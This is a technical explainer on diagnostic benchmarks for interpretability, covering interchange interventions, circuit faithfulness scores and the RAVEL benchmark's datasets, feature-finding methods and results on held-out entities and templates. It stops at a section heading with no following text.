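# Diagnostic benchmarks for interpretability: do localisation methods generalise across entity types and prompt templates?

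## What a localisation method claims and how a controlled dataset tests it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Much of their work is localisation, which means trying to identify the part of a trained language model that holds a concept, such as the continent a city is in, or carries out a task, such as working out who received a gift in a story. A localisation method takes a model and some example inputs and returns a set of internal parts.

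Such results are easy to overrate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that existing work often reports results on carefully selected examples or a narrow range of inputs, and may leave out the failures. If a method finds a "continent feature" using forty sentences about capital cities, a reader cannot tell whether it found continents, capitals, or some quirk of those sentences. Diagnostic benchmarks are meant to settle such doubts. The researcher gives every method the same controlled inputs, intervenes inside the model at the location each method identified, and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

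### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. The simplest way to generate text is to output the token with the highest logit.

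The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does this:

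h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention adds its output but before the MLP adds its own.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. Without heads, the residual stream of the final "of" in "Paris is in the continent of" would contain no information about Paris.

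The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues give the usual account, in which attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts. Researchers call any intermediate vector an activation.

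### A feature that carries a concept, a circuit that carries out a task

The simplest claim is that one neuron, meaning one entry in an activation vector, represents a concept. This is rarely true, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, the individual entries also have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

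Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the model computes a city's continent from a + b and its language from a − b. Changing either neuron alone affects both. If we rewrite the pair as a sum and a difference, we can change the continent without affecting the language by changing only the sum. This change of coordinates is a featuriser, and the chosen set of new coordinates (here, the sum) is a feature. Real featurisers do the same with thousands of coordinates, commonly through a rotation learned from data.

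A localisation claim about a task is a claim about a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them. In one much-studied task, the model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task might contain a few dozen attention heads and their connections, and the claim is that these carry out the task without help from the rest of the model. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests circuits and features in separate tracks, because a circuit has to run from input to output, whereas a feature sits at one point along the way.

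### One interchange intervention, step by step

The basic test of a feature is the interchange intervention. It needs a base input, on which the model is run, and a source input, from which the researcher takes an internal value. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about cities, people and other things, illustrates the test with Paris and Tokyo. Suppose a method identifies a feature in the residual stream at the city's name, at some layer, as carrying the continent.

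1. The researcher runs the model on the source, "Tokyo is a large city", and records the activation at "Tokyo" in that layer.
2. The researcher runs the model on the base, "Paris is in the continent of". Left alone, it outputs "Europe".
3. The researcher runs the base again and halts at the chosen layer. The featuriser converts the Paris activation and the Tokyo activation into the new coordinates. The researcher overwrites the feature's coordinates in the Paris vector with Tokyo's, leaves the other coordinates as they were, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation.
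4. The model finishes the run from there. If it now outputs "Asia", the feature has passed on this pair. If it still outputs "Europe", the feature has failed.
5. The researcher repeats the swap with a different base, "People in Paris speak". A feature that carries only the continent should leave "French" in place. An output of "Japanese" means that the feature carries language as well.

The source sentence contains no question about continents, so the swap must have transferred part of the model's representation of Tokyo rather than an answer the model was already about to output.

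The component whose activation is swapped can be a whole layer, a head or a neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many such cases as swaps of a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the activation. The operation also has several names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and resample ablation among them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, whereas Mueller and colleagues also use "activation patching" for cruder operations, such as setting an activation to zero or adding noise.

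The swap has an advantage over those cruder operations because it only gives a component values that some real input produces. This advantage shrinks somewhat when the swap changes just a few coordinates, because the patched vector then mixes values from the Paris and Tokyo inputs, and perhaps no sentence would produce that mixture.

### Why a probe is weaker evidence

An older way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept, such as a continent, from an activation. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies the method's weakness as the disconnect between the probe and the model under study. The probe's accuracy is a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe detects.

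*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. It computes the three values i + j, i + j + k, and k in parallel, then gives them output weights of 0, 1 and 0, so only the second value affects the output.

On the input (1, 2, 3), the first value is 3. A probe can recover i + j from the first value on every input, so a researcher might conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher can replace the 3 with 9, the first value from the source input (4, 5, 6). If the network used the first value this way, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because nothing later in the network takes the first value as input.

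Interventions can also mislead. If a researcher swaps in the entire Tokyo vector, the model may well output "Asia", but it may also output "Japanese" and "Japan" when asked about language and country. The "Asia" output then shows that the location matters, but not that the intervention has isolated the continent. Step 5 above guards against this. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) repeats a general requirement from earlier work that the researcher should change only the factor in question, disturb everything else as little as possible, and say beforehand which way the output ought to move.

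### Scoring a circuit

A circuit needs a different score, because the claim is that a small part of the model can perform the task on its own. The base input is the Mary and John sentence. The counterfactual input is the same sentence with "Mary gave an apple to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the base input, keeps the circuit intact, and overwrites everything outside it with values from the counterfactual run. If the circuit can perform the task on its own, the model should still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

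Let m be the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Write N for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which the researcher has overwritten every component. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

In an invented example, the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4 points higher than its logit for "John", so m(N) = 4. With everything overwritten, the logit for "John" is 2 points higher, so m(∅) = −2. With only the circuit intact, m(C) = 2.5. Faithfulness is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the gap between the empty circuit and the full model. Subtracting the logits in the opposite order flips the sign of all three m values but still gives 0.75.

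A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's logit difference. The score can fall outside this range. If m(C) were 5.2, faithfulness would be 1.2, which can happen when the circuit omits heads that reduce the logit difference. Barez and colleagues warn about this in a closely related ratio, and about denominators close to zero. For example, with m(N) = 0.3 and m(∅) = 0.1, a change of 0.1 in m(C) changes the score by 0.5.

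The whole model counts as a circuit and scores exactly 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. The score measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the task when the rest of the model is disabled, but not whether it is necessary. Many behaviours use several redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues note, so a model that loses one may still do the task through another.

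### What makes a dataset diagnostic

Both tests need a dataset that supplies, for every base input, the right answer, a matched counterfactual, and the output that the claim predicts after the swap. Ordinary text doesn't provide these. The predicted output need not be correct. In one of Mueller and colleagues' examples, the base is 17 + 25, the counterfactual is 30 + 47, and the claim is that some feature represents the carried 1. The base sum has a carry and the counterfactual doesn't, so if the claim is right, swapping the feature removes the carry and should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The model has no other obvious reason to give this wrong answer, so the test is demanding.

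Base and counterfactual inputs have to be matched carefully. Mueller and colleagues also use multiple-choice questions, where a feature might hold either the position of the right answer or the letter that labels it. Suppose the right answer is D, fourth in the base list, and second in the counterfactual list. If both lists use the letters A to D, both hypotheses predict "B" after the swap, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. If the counterfactual's options are instead labelled W, X, Y and Z, a feature for position should give "B", a feature for the letter should give "X", and an irrelevant feature should leave "D". The choice of counterfactual can also change the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in the Mary and John sentence with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to the random one, rather than whether it produces the right name.

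The dataset should also vary one thing at a time. In a dataset of facts, the things that can vary are the entity, its type, the attribute, and the prompt template. For example, Paris is an entity of type "city", and its value for the attribute "continent" is Europe. A prompt template is a sentence frame with a slot for the entity, such as "{E} is in the continent of". If a researcher tested a continent feature on new cities and new templates at once and it failed, they couldn't tell which change caused the failure.

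Last, the model has to get the examples right. If it places Tokyo in Europe, no feature will make the swap produce "Asia", and the method would be marked down for the model's error. Huang and colleagues therefore generally keep only the cases the model answers correctly, and Mueller and colleagues do the same in their feature track. As a result, the findings describe only how the model produces correct answers, and the test set differs slightly between models because they get different examples right.

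### Five meanings of "generalises"

A claim that passes on the inputs used to derive it must also hold on other inputs. Researchers say such a claim "generalises", but they use the word to mean at least five different things.

(a) It works for new entities of the same type. A method learns a continent feature from Paris, Tokyo and a few hundred other cities, and the researcher tests it with the same templates on Nairobi and Lima, which were not in the training set.

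(b) It works for new templates that ask for the same attribute. The cities stay the same and the wording changes. For example, the method may have learned from sentences like "{E} is in the continent of", and the test may use a fragment of JSON with the city filled in and the continent left blank.

(c) The same method performs best for every entity type. This claim is about the method, so the individual features it finds don't have to work across entity types. To test it, a researcher compares two methods on cities, then repeats the comparison on verbs and occupations, letting both methods learn new features each time. A method could come first on cities and last on verbs even if every city feature it found works on unseen cities.

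(d) A feature or circuit learned on one entity type or template transfers to another, meaning that it works there without relearning. A researcher might test whether a country feature learned from cities can change the country of birth that the model gives for a Nobel laureate, or whether a circuit found on "John gave an apple to" works on a sentence that describes the gift in quite different words. Transfer is usually a stricter test than generalisation to new templates, because in that test the method has normally learned from many wordings and the new ones come from the same pool.

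(e) The methods rank in the same order on another model. To test this, a researcher repeats the whole comparison on another model, such as a smaller one from a different company. The features and circuits found in the first model can't simply be transferred to the second. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no intrinsic reason for the first head of layer 3 to have the same function in two models, even if they share a design and training data. He suggests comparing circuits across models by other properties, including what the heads do, how deep they sit, when they appear in training and which other heads they work with. Comparing rankings of methods only requires running the benchmark again, without matching parts between models, and Huang and colleagues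 encourage anyone choosing a method for a new model to do so.

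## How the RAVEL benchmark is built, scored and run

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether a method can find the part of a language model's vector for an entity that carries one fact, without including the parts that carry other facts. For example, when a model processes the word "Paris" at the start of a sentence, its input doesn't yet indicate whether the sentence will be about the city's continent, language or timezone, so the vector at that word has to work for any of them.

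Huang and colleagues built RAVEL around four requirements for an interpretability method. Its results should be faithful to the model, concern causes rather than correlations, hold for similar inputs, and isolate one concept at a time. Every entity in RAVEL has several attributes so that the benchmark can test for isolation. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, this is one of two differences from earlier collections of facts. The other is that RAVEL has about ten times as many entities per type.

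### Entities, attributes and templates

| Entity type | Attributes (number of distinct values) | Entities | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country (158), continent (6), language (159), latitude (122), longitude (317), timezone (267) | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | field (7), award year (118), birth year (145), country of birth (81), gender (4) | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular (986 each) | 986 | 60 |
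| Physical object | biological category (29), colour (12), size (4), texture (2) | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty (650), gender bias (9), industry (280), work location (128) | 799 | 50 |

Each entity has a value for every attribute of its type. Seattle's entry, for instance, gives North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122 and the timezone America/Los_Angeles.

Attributes differ widely in how many distinct values they have, which affects what a method can learn. An object's texture is either hard or soft, so the training data contain many examples of both values. Every verb has its own past tense, so a past tense that appears in training, such as "wrote" or "looked", is never the answer for a new verb.

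Huang and colleagues also chose attributes that relate to each other in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone is strong evidence of its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, though both are numbers of the same kind. Some pairs of attributes may be impossible to separate. No city is in both Japan and Europe, so a feature that changes Paris's country to Japan while its continent stays Europe leaves the model with an impossible combination. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may therefore be impossible, and they treat evidence that two attributes cannot be separated as a finding about the model.

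Each template is either plain text, such as "{E} is a city in the continent of", or an imitation of JSON, a data-exchange format, that stops where the value should go, such as `[{"city": "{E}", "continent": "`. Huang and colleagues included JSON because many of these facts may have appeared in that form in a model's training data. Templates in either format can be zero-shot, with no worked example, or few-shot, with one or more examples first, as in "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. {E} is in". Templates for the other entity types follow the same pattern. One for verbs is "write: wrote; look: looked; {E}:", and one for the gender bias of an occupation is "The newspaper praised the {E} for", which the model should continue with a pronoun.

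The choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompts can affect the information in the city's vector as well as the model's accuracy. Llama2-7B is a decoder-only transformer, so the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "{E} is a city in the continent of", the question comes after the city, so the city's vector cannot reflect it. In the Toronto template, the worked example comes first, so the city's vector may contain some information about the question. A feature has to work despite this difference to generalise across both kinds of template.

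RAVEL also contains sentences from Wikipedia that mention an entity without asking for any attribute. These serve only as sources, because a base input needs an answer to score. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Poland declared 2011 the Year of Marie Curie" for Nobel laureates. A source can also be an ordinary template that asks for any attribute, not just the one under test.

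### The two splits

For the Entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assign 50 percent of the entities of each type to training, 25 percent to development and 25 percent to testing, and use the same templates in all three parts. For the Context split, they divide the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and use the same entities throughout. The researcher uses the training part to learn a method's feature, the development part to choose settings such as the feature's size, and the test part to compute the reported score.

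The public release contains 4,137 cities according to its Hugging Face card (2,041, 970 and 1,126 in the three parts), compared with 3,552 in the paper. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark from the release therefore starts from a somewhat different set of cities, even before the model affects which ones are selected.

### What the filter for Llama2-7B removes

Llama2-7B gets some of these facts wrong, so Huang and colleagues cut the dataset down before testing any method. They keep the entities of each type with the highest model accuracy across all templates, and the templates with the highest accuracy across all entities.

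| Entity type | Entities kept | Templates kept | Model's accuracy on what remains (%) | Test pairs, Entity / Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 of 3,552 | 90 of 150 | 97.1 | 15,000 / 33,000 |
| Nobel laureate | 600 of 928 | 60 of 100 | 94.3 | 9,000 / 23,000 |
| Verb | 600 of 986 | 40 of 60 | 95.1 | 12,000 / 20,000 |
| Physical object | 400 of 563 | 40 of 60 | 94.3 | 4,000 / 6,000 |
| Occupation | 400 of 799 | 30 of 50 | 96.4 | 10,000 / 16,000 |

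For most attributes, the model's output has to match the reference value. Huang and colleagues allowed an error of up to 2 in latitude and longitude, and some variation in how the model transcribes a pronunciation. They checked definitions and duties by hand, since there are many acceptable ways to say what a nurse does. Gender bias has no correct answer, so they looked for occupations that the model assigned the same gender across a set of prompts.

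The filter removes more than three quarters of the cities, presumably mostly obscure ones, and 40 percent of the city templates, which are the wordings the model handles worst. Those wordings would have been a good test of whether a feature generalises, but the test requires the model to answer correctly to begin with. RAVEL's scores therefore apply to well-known entities in wordings the model handles well.

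The filter drops whole entities and whole templates rather than single prompts, so the model still gives the wrong answer on 3 to 6 percent of the remaining prompts, depending on the entity type. The filter can also leave few templates. The four occupation attributes share 30 templates, an average of seven or eight each. A quarter of these go to the Context test, which is about two per attribute.

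A weaker model shrinks the dataset much further. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) asked only for each city's country and continent, and put five worked examples before every question to help the model. They kept only cities that had single-token names and for which the model knew both answers. This left 40 cities.

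### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

A test item consists of a base input, a source input, a target attribute and the output the model should give after the swap. The same pair of inputs can be used for both scores. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the base input is a prompt for Albert Einstein's field and the source input is the Wikipedia sentence about Marie Curie. The correct output is "chemistry" if the target attribute is the field, and "physics" if the target is the birth year.

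Write A for the target attribute, F for the feature that a method found for it, and II(F, x, x′) for the model's output on base x after F takes its value from source x′. The base is about entity E and the source is about entity E′. Then

Cause(A) = mean over pairs of [II(F, x, x′) = A_E′]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the output equals the source entity's value and 0 if it does not. For the second score, let A* stand for any other attribute of the same entity type and x* for a base that asks about it. With k attributes in the type,

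Iso(A) = 1/(k − 1) × sum over A* of (mean over pairs of [II(F, x*, x′) = A*_E])

This is the share of cases in which the model still gives the base entity's value, averaged so that each other attribute counts equally. The combined score is

Disentangle(A) = ½ × (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS), which trains a feature on examples of both kinds, has the best overall score in the paper. The table below shows its results for cities on the Entity split, with the last column calculated from the other two.

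| Attribute | Iso | Cause | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 92.1 | 69.2 | 80.7 |
| Country | 82.7 | 65.6 | 74.2 |
| Language | 86.4 | 51.7 | 69.1 |
| Latitude | 91.4 | 47.6 | 69.5 |
| Longitude | 93.1 | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| Timezone | 92.9 | 62.4 | 77.7 |
| Mean | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 |

In the country row, swapping the country feature made the model give the source city's country in 65.6 percent of the test pairs. The model kept its original answer 82.7 percent of the time when the prompt asked about something else. So the best method fails to change the country in about a third of the pairs, which is hard to guess from its Disentangle score of 74.

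An entity type's score is the mean of its attributes' scores, and the final RAVEL score is the mean over the five types. Each verb attribute therefore makes up 5 percent of the final score, and each city attribute 3.3 percent.

Some failures of isolation come from the format of the answers. Most of RAVEL's timezone names start with the continent, as in Asia/Shanghai and Europe/Moscow. Huang and colleagues report one feature for the continent that also changed the timezone 62 percent of the time.

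### How each method finds its feature

All the methods work on the 4,096-dimensional residual stream vector at the last token of the entity's name. Each returns a featuriser and, for every attribute, a set of coordinates to swap. The methods differ in the information they get during training.

| Method | Labels, as Huang and colleagues classify them | New coordinates | How the method picks the feature |
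|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | none | directions of greatest variation | a classifier's weights |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | none | 16,384 learned latents | a classifier's weights |
| RLAP | attribute values | a learned subspace and the rest | the subspace whose removal defeats a classifier |
| DBM | outputs expected after a swap | none, it uses single neurons | a learned mask |
| DAS | outputs expected after a swap | a learned rotation | the first k rotated coordinates |
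| MDBM, MDAS | the same, plus the outputs that should stay unchanged | as DBM and DAS | as DBM and DAS |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Huang and colleagues first rescale every entry to mean 0 and variance 1, then compute perpendicular directions in order of how much variation each accounts for. To find which directions relate to continents, they rotate the original vector so that these directions become its axes, and train a linear classifier to predict the continent from the rotated coordinates. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) pushes most weights to zero, and the coordinates whose weights stay above a threshold become the feature.

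Huang and colleagues describe PCA as unsupervised, though the classifier that selects the components uses attribute labels. In practice the labels made little difference. The classifier mostly picked the first components at every penalty strength, and the largest features scored best for most attributes. A direction with large variation does not necessarily separate one attribute from the others.

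A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the vector h in more coordinates than it started with, only a few of which should be active at once:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of f are the new coordinates, usually called latents, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h from them. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖₂ + ‖f‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second encourages sparse latents. Huang and colleagues trained one autoencoder per entity type, each with 16,384 latents, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention entities from the training set. They then chose latents for each attribute with the same kind of classifier they used for PCA.

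The other featurisers can be undone exactly, apart from rounding, but ĥ is never quite h, so the autoencoder changes the activation even if the researcher swaps nothing. When Chaudhary and Geiger encoded and decoded GPT-2 small's city vectors with an autoencoder called Bloom, at an early layer and without any swap, the model answered only 56 percent of their country prompts correctly. Later versions of the test also choose the latents differently. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a mask trained to transfer values from Tokyo to Paris instead of a classifier's weights. A score for "an SAE on RAVEL" therefore depends on how the latents are chosen as well as on the autoencoder.

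The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses attribute values as labels from the start. It removes a k-dimensional subspace from the vector and trains a classifier to predict the attribute from what remains. The k rows of the matrix W are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, θ holds the classifier's weights, and CE stands for cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

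min over θ, max over W of CE(θᵀf, A_E), where f = (I − WᵀW)h

Training adjusts θ to predict the continent as accurately as possible, and adjusts W to make that prediction as inaccurate as possible. When even the best classifier does poorly, the subspace must have contained the information that a linear classifier could use, so that subspace is the feature.

RLAP shares the weakness of probes because its training never involves the model's output. Huang and colleagues also had to simplify the labels for attributes with very many possible values, such as longitude, so for these the probe learns to predict only the first token of the answer.

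Differential binary masking (DBM) trains on interventions instead. It leaves the neurons as they are and learns a number m for each one, which determines how far that neuron takes its value from the source:

h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h_base + σ(m/T) ∘ h_source

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model continues its run from h_new, and training minimises CE(output, A_E′) + λ‖m‖₁, where the second term is meant to keep the mask sparse. For example, if the base is about Paris, the source is about Tokyo and the attribute is continent, training raises the probability of "Asia".

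As the temperature T falls, this blend becomes a choice between the two cities' values. Suppose a neuron has m = 0.001. At the starting temperature of 0.01, σ(m/T) = σ(0.1) is about 0.52, so the neuron takes roughly half its value from each city. By the end, T is 0.0000001 and σ(10,000) is effectively 1, so the whole value comes from Tokyo. The feature consists of the neurons that end up switched to Tokyo's value. DBM cannot separate two attributes that share a neuron, because it can only select whole neurons.

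Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) removes that restriction by learning the coordinates as well. In its original form it learns a full rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space and swaps the first k rotated coordinates. A full rotation is expensive to compute, so Huang and colleagues learn only the k perpendicular directions they need. With those directions as the rows of W, the intervention is

h_new = (I − WᵀW)h_base + WᵀW h_source

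In a two-neuron example, let the base vector be (3, 1), the source vector (5, 7), and the only row of W (1/√2, 1/√2), which picks out the sum of the two neurons. The base has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source has a sum of 12. The formula gives (7, 5), whose sum is 12 and whose difference is still 2. Both neurons have changed, but only their sum has come from the source, a swap that DBM could not have made.

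DAS learns W by running such interventions on training pairs and minimising CE(output, A_E′), with the model's weights frozen. Its loss, like DBM's, covers only the Cause part of the test, so it doesn't penalise a subspace that changes the language, continent and timezone along with the country. This happens often on the Entity split, where DAS's country feature has a Cause score of 83.8 and an Iso score of 30.1.

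The multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, add the missing term. For every other attribute A*, training includes pairs in which the base asks about A* and the right output is the base entity's own value. The loss becomes

L = CE(output, A_E′) + 1/(k − 1) × sum over A* of CE(output on x*, A*_E)

When MDAS or MDBM is trained to isolate a city's continent, the loss includes five terms that penalise changes to the city's other attributes, each with a weight of one fifth. The loss therefore rises if swapping the continent feature from Tokyo into Paris also changes the language from "French" to "Japanese". For the country feature, MDAS scores 52.6 points higher than DAS on isolation and 18.2 points lower on effect. MDAS and MDBM have an advantage over the other methods because their loss is very close to the benchmark's metric.

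The RAVEL experiments take little computing power by current standards. Huang and colleagues ran them all on a single graphics card. DAS with a 128-dimensional feature took about 50 seconds per 1,000 training examples, and DBM took about 35. RLAP with a subspace of the same size was much slower, taking about an hour for its 100 iterations.

### What a feature that changes nothing would score

When Cause and Iso are averaged, a method that finds nothing still scores about half the model's accuracy. If the method returns an empty feature, the swap does nothing and the model gives its usual answers. Iso then equals the model's accuracy, because the answers to the other questions don't change. Cause is near zero, because the answer matches the source's value only if the two entities already share it or the model gives that value by mistake.

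For cities, an empty feature would score (97.1 + 0) / 2, or about 48.6. The mean accuracy over the five entity types is 95.4, so its final RAVEL score would be about 47.7. Both scores are calculated from the published accuracies, since Huang and colleagues did not run such a baseline.

It also assumes that the test for Cause leaves out pairs of entities that share the same value. Huang and colleagues do not say whether it does, but their results for the size of physical objects strongly suggest so. There are only four sizes (mm, cm, m and km), so two objects drawn at random would match at least a quarter of the time, however common each size is. If matching pairs counted, a feature that did almost nothing would have a Cause score of around 25 or more. DBM's feature for size on the Entity split left the other attributes unchanged in 98.0 percent of cases, yet its Cause score is 2.0.

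DBM had, in effect, found nothing, and its Disentangle score for size is 50.0. PCA's feature for size changed the size in 50.5 percent of the pairs, but it disturbed the other attributes so much that its Iso score was 27.7 and its Disentangle score 39.1. Whether a feature that does nothing is better than one that changes too much depends on what the researcher wants it for, which the average doesn't take into account. The selection of settings adds to the problem, because Huang and colleagues keep whichever settings have the highest Disentangle score on the development part. When a method cannot separate an attribute, the selected feature may well be one that does almost nothing.

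At the opposite extreme, Huang and colleagues ran a baseline that swaps the whole vector, and it got a Disentangle score of 40.5 on the Entity split. If the swap carried over every fact about the source entity, Cause would be 100 and Iso would be somewhat above zero, because some entities share attributes, as Paris and Rome share a continent. The Disentangle score, which averages the two, would then be above 50. A score of 40.5 means Cause was at most 81, so at least 19% of the time the model did not give the source's value even though its entire vector at that token came from the source.

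The empty feature scores 47.7 on the Entity split. PCA (39.5) and the whole-vector swap score below that, while the sparse autoencoder (48.6) and RLAP (48.8) score about one point above it. MDAS scores 60.1, about 12 points above the empty feature.

A feature with a Disentangle score near 48 can still change the model's answers. For cities, the autoencoder's features have a mean Iso of 81.9 and a mean Cause of 23.7, so they have little effect on either the target attribute or the others. RLAP's features average 51.6 and 46.2, so they change the target attribute almost half the time and the others about as often. The Disentangle scores, 52.8 and 48.9, are only four points apart, so anyone comparing methods on RAVEL also needs the Iso and Cause scores.

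The score of an empty feature differs between versions of the benchmark. MIB uses only the country, continent and language of cities, and Mueller and colleagues arrange the data so that half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under intervention. An empty feature would be right on the other half, so it also starts from about 50 in MIB. Chaudhary and Geiger plot an empty intervention next to their results. Their baseline should be higher than RAVEL's because many of their city pairs already share a continent. They run 1,600 interventions per attribute on 40 cities, which requires pairing every city with every city, including itself.

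### One vector, at the last token of the name

Every intervention in the original benchmark takes place at the last token of the entity's name. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into two tokens, for example, so the researcher swaps the feature at the second, "is". Earlier work suggests that the model gathers its information about an entity at this position. Huang and colleagues intervene on the residual stream because every layer's output has to pass through it.

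Results also depend on the layer. The country features that MDAS finds in early layers fail on new cities. Cause is fairly high from layer 8 onwards, while Iso rises from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaks. The attributes seem to become easier to separate as the model processes the name. The paper is not entirely clear about which layers produced the published scores. Its main text describes trying all 32 and reporting the best, but its appendix lists layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else.

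At some depth the model also moves the information to later tokens. Chaudhary and Geiger find that DAS performs worse after layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which they attribute to knowledge about the city moving away from the city's token. So a good method can score low if it is applied in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues present the single site as a way to get baseline results, and expect the best methods to use other tokens too.

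Sun and colleagues tried this on a newer model, Llama3-8B. Their method, HyperDAS, trains a second network that takes in a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both inputs, then selects the tokens and the subspace for the swap. MDAS, restricted to the last token of the name, had a mean Disentangle score of 76.0 over the five entity types. HyperDAS, with a separate network for each type, scored 84.7. For city names three tokens long, HyperDAS took the value from the last token of the source's name at least 95 percent of the time, but tended to write it into the second-to-last token of the base's name.

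A second version of HyperDAS complicates this apparent case for dropping the fixed site. Sun and colleagues trained it to treat base and source alike, and on the same three-token names it consistently preferred the last token in both. Its Disentangle score for cities is 83.9, against 82.4 for the version that writes elsewhere and 66.9 for MDAS. Most of the gain over MDAS on cities therefore probably comes from something other than the choice of token, possibly the subspace. HyperDAS can adjust the subspace to each pair of inputs, while MDAS uses the same one for every pair.

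## What held-out entities and held-out templates each test

Most of the scores above come from the Entity split, which holds out entities, whereas the Context split holds out templates. The table below gives Huang and colleagues' Disentangle scores for both splits, along with the Cause and Iso scores they are based on. The Cause and Iso figures are means of the published scores for the five entity types. Each cell lists the Entity score first, then the Context score.

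| Method | Disentangle | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5 / 39.1 | 53.1 / 53.8 | 25.8 / 24.4 |
| SAE | 48.6 / 46.8 | 29.2 / 32.0 | 67.9 / 61.6 |
| RLAP | 48.8 / 50.9 | 38.3 / 45.5 | 59.4 / 56.2 |
| DBM | 52.2 / 49.8 | 43.3 / 42.5 | 61.0 / 57.1 |
| DAS | 56.5 / 57.3 | 47.7 / 63.5 | 65.2 / 51.1 |
| MDBM | 53.7 / 53.9 | 46.8 / 47.7 | 60.7 / 60.0 |
| MDAS | 60.1 / 65.6 | 32.5 / 48.2 | 87.8 / 83.0 |

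Which split is harder depends on the method. PCA, the sparse autoencoder and DBM score up to 2.4 points lower on new templates than on new entities, while the other four score up to 5.5 points higher. The methods rank in nearly the same order on both splits, but RLAP overtakes DBM on new templates.

The smaller differences mean little because each score comes from a single run and the two test sets contain different items. The baseline that swaps the whole vector learns no feature, so it cannot overfit to entities or templates, yet its scores on the two splits still differ by a point (40.5 and 39.5).

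The Disentangle score also hides some large changes. DAS has about the same Disentangle score on both splits, even though its Cause score is 16 points higher on new templates and its Iso score is 14 points lower. Feature size could explain part of this. Huang and colleagues choose the size that does best on the development data, and find that larger features generally raise Cause and lower Iso. A larger DAS feature on the Context split would therefore produce this pattern. Size alone is a less convincing explanation for MDAS, whose Cause score rises by 16 points while its Iso score falls by only 5.

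Which split is harder also depends on the entity type. All seven methods score lower on new templates than on new entities for cities, but higher for physical objects. MDAS scores 73.4 on new entities and 70.6 on new templates for cities, compared with 60.9 and 73.4 for objects. The amount of training data may be part of the reason, since methods learn from about 400 of the 800 cities but only 200 of the 400 objects.

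### How a probe can pass by memorising

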